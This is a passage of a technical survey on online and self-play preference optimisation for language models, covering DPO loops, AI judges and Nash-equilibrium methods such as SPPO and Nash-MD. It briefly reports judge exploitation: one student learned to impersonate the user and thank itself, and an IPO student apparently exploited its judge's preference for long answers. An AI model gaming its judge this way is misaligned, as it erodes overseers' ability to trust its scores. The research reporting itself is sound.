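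SPIN's scores also vary between reruns. Both of the later papers ran it from Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat examples, but its GSM8K score after the second iteration was 32.85 in one and 39.67 in the other. That difference alone moves a ten-test average by about 0.7 points, which is more than most of the changes between iterations that these papers interpret. SPACE's three-point lead is probably too large to be noise of this kind, but SPIN's decline after its peak, 0.76 points in one paper and 0.52 in the other on Zephyr-7B, may be noise.

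## Adding a judge: repeated preference optimisation on fresh samples

In SPIN, the answers in the dataset limit how much the student can improve. Adding a judge removes this limit because the student writes both answers in each pair and the judge picks the better one. The dataset then only needs to contain prompts.

Adding a judge also removes SPIN's fixed point, because the student no longer has a distribution of good answers to match. Training instead moves the student towards the answers that the judge scores highest.

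### From one-off labels to repeated rounds

Developers built this loop in stages. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, but it fitted a reward model to them and trained with reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback (2023), the public dataset that Tsai and colleagues later used, has four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 marked each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Hugging Face's Zephyr project ran DPO once on pairs of these answers, none of which came from the student, to produce the DPO model that SPIN overtook in the previous section.

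Later in 2023, Jing Xu et al. and Wei Xiong et al. used iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels fresh answers from the student at each iteration. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang et al. (2024) point out that the reward model was trained on stored answers, which resemble the student's answers less and less as the student changes. They therefore replace the reward model with a large language model that judges each pair of answers directly.

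### Online AI feedback, step by step

1. *Sample.* Take a prompt and draw two answers from the current student.
2. *Judge.* Show the judge a rubric and both answers, and ask for a "1" or a "2". Record the probabilities of these two tokens, repeat with the answers in the opposite order, and average, since the order sways the judge.
3. *Label.* Mark the answer with the higher average probability as preferred.
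4. *Update.* Take one gradient step on the DPO loss with a batch of 128 pairs.
5. *Repeat* with the updated student.

Step 4 simplifies the gradient. The student's parameters affect the loss both directly and by changing which answers are sampled for judging. A full gradient would include both effects and require reinforcement learning methods. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on sampling and treat the answers and labels as fixed data.

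The student was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters compared this student's answers with those of one trained offline on stored pairs, and marked each answer from 1 to 5. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in two sets of dialogues, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The last two rows use other losses instead of DPO's. IPO pushes the gap between the two answers in a pair towards a fixed size, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

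| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean mark, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

On summaries, offline DPO overfitted and its win rate fell sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Raters also compared four models at once, trained with online DPO, offline DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They chose the online DPO model 58% of the time and one of the other three 16% of the time, and the rest were ties. The online DPO model wrote longer answers, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher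 among answers of similar length.

These margins are large, but the online student learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on fresh answers, while the offline student learned from human labels on stored ones, so both the labels and the answers differed. Freshness alone cannot explain the result, because when the judge was no larger than the student, the online student's mean score on summaries was 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's. Direct judging also mattered. When Guo and colleagues used the reward model from their AI-feedback baseline in the same online loop, the resulting student won less than 30% of comparisons with the student PaLM 2-L had judged directly.

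Developers can change what this kind of judge rewards by rewriting its prompt. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to favour short answers, and then very short ones, the student's average length on the helpfulness task fell from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40 respectively. The mean human mark also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the SFT model. In early runs, the student had learned to continue the conversation as the user and thank itself for being helpful. Adding a line to the judge's prompt stopped this.

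### Why fresh answers should help

The source of the answers matters in DPO because real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers, and mostly ones the model being trained is unlikely to write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) checked this on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the starting models gave their own samples higher probabilities than the stored answers in all cases. With unlimited data covering every possible answer, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss would have the same minimum wherever the pairs came from.

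The gradient shows what the student gains from its own samples. If the reference is the current student $\pi_t$, then initially every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half.

1. The update pushes an answer $y$ up when it wins and down when it loses. If $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the chance that $y$ beats another of the student's answers, its average push is proportional to $2P(y\succ\pi_t)-1$.
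2. The student's own probabilities determine how often each answer comes up. The $-1$ contributes nothing on average, because a change that raises some probabilities must lower others by the same total.
3. What remains is the gradient of a win rate:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}=2\beta\,\nabla_\theta P(\pi_\theta\succ\pi_t)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}.$$

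The first update on fresh pairs therefore makes the judge more likely, on average, to prefer the student's answers to those it gave before the update. If the answers come from another model, step 2 fails. The update then improves how the student ranks that model's answers, and the student's own writing improves only to the extent that the training generalises to it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds that the benefit grows over iterations because a better student samples good answers more often. Its lower bound on the data needed by offline learners that sample only from the starting model contains a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. On-policy DPO avoids this factor if each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on how well the starting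 model covers good answers.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in labels that makes the earlier comparison hard to interpret. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline student trained on these labels directly. For the online student, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge fresh samples. Neither student therefore had better information about quality, and both used the IPO loss.

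The online student still reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and it generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Its lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness. The result is more convincing because Tang and colleagues had tuned only the offline runs. They then tested five possible causes of the gap.

| Suggested cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement on three datasets |
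| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs that the finished online student wrote | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline students are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy on stored pairs with win rate | Almost no correlation |
| The loss compares two answers | Train only on the winner of each pair | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The students are too small | Repeat with students of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

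The shuffling test is the most informative of these. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, apart from numerical noise. Training on them in random order loses most of the advantage, although a little shuffling does no harm. The advantage depends on the student seeing each pair at about the stage when it would have written those answers itself. Chatbot Arena data were again the exception, with shuffled pairs coming close to the online result.

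Another experiment supports the same explanation. Offline training worked much better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, which is the student's starting point, than when both came from later students, even though the later students were better.

Offline students learned to pick the preferred stored answer 60% to 70% of the time, while online students did so less than half the time on the same pairs, yet wrote better answers. Online students never train on those pairs, and the answers they learn to rank keep changing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from fairly small models of an older design, with another model in place of human raters.

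### How fresh is fresh enough

Generating new answers after every update is slow, so it helps to know how stale they can be. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept a separate copy of the student for sampling and varied how many updates passed before they synchronised it. The student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For 1,000 real chatbot prompts, a reward model of similar size scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer. GPT-4o graded AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the rival benchmark from LMSYS. (Two column headings in the paper's main results appear to be swapped, and the figures below follow its later results.)

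| Sampler synchronised | Maths (Math500) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

The chatbot runs are the cleanest test of drift because only the age of the sampler varied. All runs used the same reward model and reference policy, and even the offline run used answers from the student's own starting version. The sampler's age made a difference of more than 20 points on AlpacaEval. Synchronising every ten updates gave almost the same score there as synchronising after every update, but the score on Arena-Hard was seven points lower.

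Tsai and colleagues cite this as support for sampling once per iteration, but their iterations are far longer. Each covers about 21,000 prompts, compared with 320 for ten updates in the chatbot runs and 6,400 for 100 updates in the maths runs. On the chatbot prompts, an interval of 100 updates was already too unstable to use. These results show that slightly stale answers do little harm, but not how much a loop with only three or four iterations loses.

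Part of the gain did not reflect better general ability. Training on chatbot prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Training on a mixture of chatbot and maths prompts raised the Math500 score to 57.3 and AlpacaEval slightly, to 65.6.

The loss seems to matter less than the samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt, performed about as well as online DPO on most tests. But both need careful tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues report that training with DPO often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting. In Tsai and colleagues' own experiments, online DPO produced a model that scored lower than the one it started from, but they had tuned only the learning rate and drew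 no conclusion from the result.

### A fixed or a moving reference

A loop can draw fresh samples while keeping the same reference policy. Guo and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference throughout, whereas SPIN and Direct Nash Optimization reset it to $\pi_t$ at every iteration.

Whether the reference is fixed or moves each round matters most when the judge has only a slight preference. Suppose a student gives answers A and B with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), $\beta=0.1$, and the judge prefers B 51% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, B's score is 0.04 higher, so an exact update multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ and raises its probability to 0.27. With a fixed reference, the probability stays at 0.27 in all later rounds. With a moving reference, each round multiplies the odds again, and the probability reaches 0.93 after ten rounds. If the judge instead prefers B 80% of the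 time, one exact update raises the probability above 0.999 with either kind of reference. Moving the reference therefore mostly amplifies slight preferences, and some of these will be quirks of the judge.

A fixed reference can nevertheless make training unstable. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online maths runs with a fixed reference, answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. Short answers had been correct more often at the start, and the unstable student went too far in favouring them. Synchronising the reference together with the sampler prevented the collapse. This probably helped because, once the student is far from a fixed reference, the two answers in a fresh pair can have very different implicit rewards before the student has trained on them, so some pairs get nearly full weight and others almost none. After the reference is reset to the current student, every pair starts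 with a weight of one half. For the chatbot prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed, and training remained stable when the sampler was fresh enough.

### Which answers to label and which to train on

Guo and colleagues labelled every pair, and the student's behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs, to change visibly. Labelling that many pairs with a powerful judge is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise in which developers sample one batch from the student before training starts or resumes, label it once and mix it with stored pairs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) instead limits how much the judge is used. Its student, Claude Haiku 4.5, learns to write plans for alignment research, and its expert judge is Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Training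 on the expert's scores throughout is too expensive to be practical, so it serves only as an upper benchmark for performance. The method uses Haiku 4.5 for routine grading and adds written feedback from Opus on a limited number of answers.

A judge can also score answers instead of choosing between two. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such scores to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the student's answers. They report that the judge's scores agree with human judgements more often than its pairwise choices do, and that their method beats Guo and colleagues' on MT-Bench.

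Once the labels exist, developers still have to choose which answers to train on. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, set the best-scoring answer against $k$ others at once. Taking the $k$ lowest scores is simple, but several of them may be near-copies of the same bad answer. One alternative sorts the answers into $k$ clusters by meaning and takes the worst from each. Another, called Opt-Select, picks the set $S$ of $k$ answers that minimises

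$$\text{Cost}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average score and $v_i$ is a vector that represents the answer's meaning. The cost is high when a bad answer lies far from every member of $S$. The method rests on the assumption that making one answer less likely also makes its neighbours less likely, so a few well-spread examples can suppress many bad answers.

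Gupta and colleagues report the best AlpacaEval results to date for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their selection method reduces memory use during training but not the amount of judging, because every sampled answer must be scored before selection. The benefit of using more answers per prompt may depend on the task. On maths, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and found no substantial difference from using a single random pair.

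## Preferences as a two-player game

The online loops in the previous section mostly use the DPO loss, which assumes that each answer has a single score. When a judge compares answers two at a time, its choices may not fit any such set of scores. They define a *general preference function*, $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to prompt $x$. The only requirement is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1, so an answer compared with itself gets 0.5. Several methods optimize this function directly by treating training as a game between two policies. Each prompt has its own game, so the formulas below leave out $x$.

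### When one score per answer fails

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.6. No set of scores can reproduce these cyclic preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Developers can fit Bradley-Terry scores anyway. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit ties B with C and puts A 0.41 above both. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually wins only 40%. With these scores, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF would produce a student that answers A 97% of the time. A rival that always answered C would beat that student in 59% of comparisons.

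A population's preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) imagine three groups of labellers of almost equal size. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, another prefers 3 to 2, and all are otherwise indifferent. Overall, each of these preferences wins about two thirds of the time. A tiny change in the groups' sizes can then completely change the answer the student learns by maximising a fitted reward. The student gives answer 1 every time if the first group is one percentage point smaller than a third of the population, and answer 2 every time if it is slightly larger than a third.

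### The preference game

In the preference game, each of two players chooses a policy, and the judge compares one answer from each. A player's payoff is its win rate,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

and the other player's payoff is 1 minus that. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

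If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. No policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that $\pi^*$ exists if policies can choose between answers at random.

For the circular example, let the equilibrium give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each answer must win exactly half its comparisons against this mixture:

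$$0.5a+0.8b+0.4c=0.5,\qquad 0.2a+0.5b+0.7c=0.5,\qquad 0.6a+0.3b+0.5c=0.5.$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is $(1/3,\,1/6,\,1/2)$. Each answer's share is proportional to the judge's margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and A beats B by the widest margin. In the example with three groups, the equilibrium is about 34%, 34% and 32%, and it barely changes when the groups change size.

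*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this policy the minimax winner, a term from voting theory. If the judge's preferences do come from scores, the minimax winner gives the answer with the highest score.

### One model on both sides

Solving such a game normally means training two players against each other, which is notoriously unstable and, with language models, requires holding two large models in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough because the game is symmetric. If both players start with the same policy and learn by the same rule, they face the same payoffs and make the same update in every round, so their policies stay identical.

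The student can therefore play against itself, and an answer's reward is its expected win rate against the student's own samples:

$$r_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward changes whenever the student does. A KL penalty keeps each new student close to the last:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;P(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

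This is the RLHF objective with $r_t$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, so it has the solution derived in the first section:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\eta}.$$

A large $\eta$ means small steps. Some of the papers below use the inverse of this $\eta$, and their formulas are converted here to match. The new student always wins at least half its comparisons with the old one, because keeping $\pi_t$ would score exactly 0.5 with no penalty, and the maximum cannot be lower than that.

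### Beating the last student and going in circles

A student can improve on the previous one without getting closer to the equilibrium. In the circular example, with a uniform starting policy and $\eta=0.1$, A wins 56.7% of comparisons against a uniform opponent, and B and C win 46.7% each. Dividing A's lead of 0.1 by $\eta$ gives 1, so the update multiplies A's odds against each of the others by $e\approx2.72$. The new probabilities are about $(0.58, 0.21, 0.21)$. A started at its equilibrium share of one third and is now above it, while C has fallen further below its equilibrium share of one half. The larger share of A makes C the best answer in a later round, and a larger share of C then favours B.

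| Student | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 1 update | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After 2 updates | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| After 5 updates | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| After 7 updates | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| After 10 updates | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Average of all eleven students | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Each of the ten updates produces a student that beats the previous one, but the student after ten updates wins only 35% of comparisons with the student after two. An opponent that always answered A would beat the latest student 74% of the time, but no opponent would beat the average of all eleven students more than 52% of the time.

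The reason the average does better is visible in the update. Taking logarithms and adding up $T$ updates from a uniform start gives, for any two answers,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_{T+1}(y')}=\frac{T}{\eta}\Big[P(y\succ\bar\pi_T)-P(y'\succ\bar\pi_T)\Big],\qquad \bar\pi_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t.$$

The average $\bar\pi_T$ appears because playing $T$ opponents once each gives the same total as playing their average $T$ times. Unless some answer's probability becomes extremely small, the bracket must shrink as $T$ grows, so all answers end up with nearly the same win rate against the average, which is the property that defined the equilibrium above. The latest student lacks this property, and in this example every exact update increases its KL divergence from the equilibrium. The proofs also need smaller steps for longer runs, because otherwise the swings become too wide for the average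 to settle.

To deploy the average, developers would have to store every earlier student and pick one at random for each answer. They deploy the last student instead, which this kind of guarantee doesn't cover.

Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, SPO, uses the win rate as a reward for any standard reinforcement learning method. Their theorem applies to the average student, and they tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one task, they used a circular rule to compare the final positions of a simulated ant-like robot walking on a plane. Each end point lost to points in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point farther from the centre won. During training, the robot's end points moved in full circles. Averaged over the run, these end points roughly matched the equilibrium, although the policy at any one moment headed for a single place.

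### SPPO: fitting win rates with a squared loss

Swamy and colleagues left language models to later work. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, arrived independently at almost the same name and the same exponential update. Their method, SPPO, replaces reinforcement learning with a regression. In the exact update, an answer's log-probability changes by $r_t(y)/\eta-\log Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with the constant $1/(2\eta)$ and fit the student to the result:

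$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\frac1\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\frac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the answer's average win rate against a handful of samples. An answer should become more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. For the same purpose, Rosset and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss on the difference between two answers' win rates.

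Because each answer has its own target, SPPO gives different losses to the two students in the first section's invented example, which had the same DPO loss. With a single pair, a label that is certain and $\eta=0.1$, the targets are +5 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one. On the scale that Wu and colleagues use to compare losses, the student whose changes match these targets has a loss of 0, and the one that became less likely to write either answer has a loss of 2.

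The published settings differ greatly from the theory. Wu and colleagues prove that the average student approaches the equilibrium if the steps shrink as the run gets longer. In their experiments, $\eta$ is 0.001 in the notation used here. The target for an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons is then a rise of 100 in its log-probability. An answer that starts at −40 cannot rise that far, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0. The targets can therefore give only the direction of the change, and its size depends on the learning rate and the single pass over each batch. The same was true of SPIN with its small $\lambda$.

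### The SPPO experiment

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, split into three iterations. The student wrote five answers per prompt, and a judge called PairRM compared them. The student then trained on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, roughly a twentieth of the student's size, and its makers trained it on human preference data. It compares two answers at a time, and nothing in its design prevents it from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

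The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Wu and colleagues ran the DPO and IPO loops themselves with the same prompts and judge.

| Student and loss | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Answer length in characters, start / end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SPPO | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 1,899 / 2,066 |
| Mistral 7B, SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 1,676 / 2,163 |
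| Mistral 7B, DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 1,676 / 2,189 |
| Mistral 7B, IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 1,676 / 2,760 |

These gains are large for a very small judge, and they exceed what the judge could achieve by selection alone. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from Mistral before SPPO training, the win rate was 22.5%, lower than SPPO reached after one iteration. The gains were smaller on tests with an answer key. Mistral's Open LLM Leaderboard average rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two iterations, then fell to 66.4.

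SPPO's advantage over DPO is less certain. A DPO model that the company Snorkel had already trained from the same Mistral checkpoint, with the same judge and three iterations, scored 26.4%. SPPO beat it by 2.1 points, about half the gap between the two DPO models. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO and got the same poor result as in their online DPO run, again with limited tuning.

Success in the game is measured by how often the judge prefers one student to another. IPO did best by this measure, with PairRM preferring its final student to SPPO's in 55% of comparisons, but GPT-4 Turbo rated SPPO well above IPO on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. If so, IPO came closer to the equilibrium of PairRM's game, and its benchmark score fell because PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

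### Guarantees for the last student

A penalty for straying from the original model can stop the circling. Munos and colleagues subtract $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each player's payoff and add the opponent's penalty back, so that the game stays symmetric. This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*_\tau)/\tau}.$$

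In the circular example, with a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, this equilibrium is about $(0.44, 0.20, 0.37)$. Always answering A beats it 52% of the time, so the penalty makes the target slightly exploitable but also lets training reach that target.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, has two steps:

1. *Blend.* Pull the student towards the reference: $\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\tau/\eta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\tau/\eta}$.
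2. *Update against the blend.* Use the blend as both starting point and opponent: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)/\eta}$.

They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t)+\frac{2}{\eta^2}.$$

The first term shrinks the distance at every step, and the second is an error that smaller steps reduce. Increasing $\eta$ on a suitable schedule brings the distance after $T$ updates below $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.1$, this bound falls below 1 only after about 800 exact updates, whereas SPPO-style loops run only three updates. The theorem shows that the distance converges to zero, but its bound is too loose to be useful after three updates.

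Sampling whole answers from the blend is also infeasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. On a summarisation task graded by PaLM 2, the student trained against the best blend beat the one trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and the one trained against the fixed SFT model in 84%.

Pure self-play already has the right stopping point if the loss is suitable. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied the IPO loss, whose fixed target for the gap is $1/(2\tau)$:

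$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

On stored pairs, this loss trains the student against whichever model wrote the answers. If both answers come from the current student, the gradient is zero only at $\pi^*_\tau$, and the expected update points in the same direction as the self-play update in the regularised game. Online DPO with a fixed reference generally stops at a different policy. With two answers and a judge that prefers one of them 80% of the time, DPO's solution at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies that answer's odds by about a million, while online IPO's solution at $\tau=0.1$ multiplies them by about 20. DPO's solution is so much more extreme because it depends on Bradley-Terry scores, which have no upper limit, while online IPO's depends on win rates, which cannot exceed 1.

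Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter student. Online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons and Nash-MD in 62%, and was level with a version of IPO that samples from a Nash-MD blend. This reverses the ranking by Munos and colleagues, in which Nash-MD beat a form of self-play with the same expected update as online IPO. The reversal is probably because IPO learns from both answers in a pair, whereas Nash-MD updates on only one, so IPO's gradient is less noisy. This seems to have mattered more than the choice of opponent.

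Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove that training reaches the stopping point for an idealised version of their method, INPO. Identifying the stopping point alone does not establish this. INPO starts each update from Nash-MD's blend but keeps the current student as the opponent. The loss is IPO's, with the blend as the reference policy and $1/(2\eta)$ as the target gap. Alami and colleagues had used the same kind of blended reference to steady SPIN. INPO also needs fewer judgements than SPPO because it does not estimate an answer's win rate. It can use single win-or-lose labels instead, since their errors cancel on average if the current student wrote both answers.

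INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. This is higher than SPPO's 38.8%, but SPPO started from a different model.

Later work mostly tries to make the last student converge faster or more reliably. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reduces the error by a constant factor at every update, but each update takes two iterations, and the theory treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes a more realistic policy with shared parameters. It proves that the last student of online IPO converges with high probability, but its analysis also points to a possible instability, which its own method, Nash Prox, is meant to remove. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) tightens the bound on how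 much a rival could gain, from $1/\sqrt T$ for INPO to $1/T$.

| Method | Game | What the student trains on | Guarantee for exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | No penalty | Win rate as a reward | Average student |
| SPPO | No penalty | Each answer's win rate | Average student, error of order $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Win rate against a blend | Last student, KL of order $1/T$ |
| Online IPO | Penalised | Gap between two fresh answers | Stops only at the equilibrium; last-student proof in 2025 |
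| INPO | Penalised | Gap, measured from a blend | Last student, KL of order $1/T$ |
| EGPO | Penalised | Two iterations per update | Last student, constant-factor reduction per update |

### Do real judges go in circles?

The case for this approach depends on how often circles occur. Most of these papers cite psychology, particularly a 1969 study in which Amos Tversky found circles in individual people's choices. Swamy and colleagues add that circles are likely in any dataset that pools many raters. Tsai and colleagues cite a proof by Liu et al. (2025) that circles arise with high probability under one standard type of preference model, but the proof concerns assumed preferences and doesn't count circles in a real judge's choices. Zhang and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry reward models predict human choices with only about 70% accuracy and models that compare two answers do clearly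 better. This is weak evidence for circles, since a model that sees both answers at once could be more accurate even if people's preferences were perfectly consistent.

Two of the papers publish win rates between their own models, and these show little sign of circles. Munos and colleagues had PaLM 2 compare 14 summarisation models with one another. Their RLHF model beat the self-play model, the self-play model beat an average of earlier policies, and that average beat the RLHF model, each in about 51% of comparisons. Margins this small could easily be noise, and one Nash-MD model beat all 13 others. Wu and colleagues had PairRM compare 11 models, and the results form a strict ranking, even though PairRM's design allows circles.

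However, these win rates are averages over many prompts, and the game is separate for each prompt. A judge could have circular preferences on many individual prompts that cancel out in the average. Counting these circles would require comparing every pair among several answers to the same prompt, as PairRM does for five answers at a time during SPPO training.

The training results do not suggest that circles are a major obstacle either. If they were, losses that allow for circles should beat DPO consistently. SPPO and IPO are both designed to reach an equilibrium, but in Wu and colleagues' runs, only SPPO beat DPO, while IPO did worse. SPPO's separate target for each answer and IPO's drift towards long answers explain these results better than circles do. DPO in a loop is also closer to the game than its derivation from the Bradley-Terry model suggests. The previous section argued, without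 using that model, that DPO's first step on fresh pairs raises the student's win rate. Swamy and colleagues also expect that DPO may find the equilibrium on average if developers collect fresh preferences often enough.

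## Direct Nash Optimization: a stronger model as judge and as source of answers

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) starts from the preference game and reduces to running DPO in a loop. Unlike the loops described so far, it uses a teacher. In the version that Rosset and colleagues trained, GPT-4 Turbo scores the student's answers and adds one of its own for each prompt. The student therefore learns from both its own best answers and the teacher's.

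### A regression on win rates

The exact update in the preference game multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r_t(y)/\eta}$, where $r_t(y)$ is the answer's win rate against the current student. Comparing two answers removes the normalising constant:

$$\eta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}=r_t(y_1)-r_t(y_2).$$

Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the left side with the student in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_{t+1}$, and $\Delta_t$ for the right side. DNO turns both into probabilities with the logistic function and fits one to the other with a cross-entropy loss:

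$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DNO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta_t)\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)+\sigma(-\Delta_t)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\big].$$

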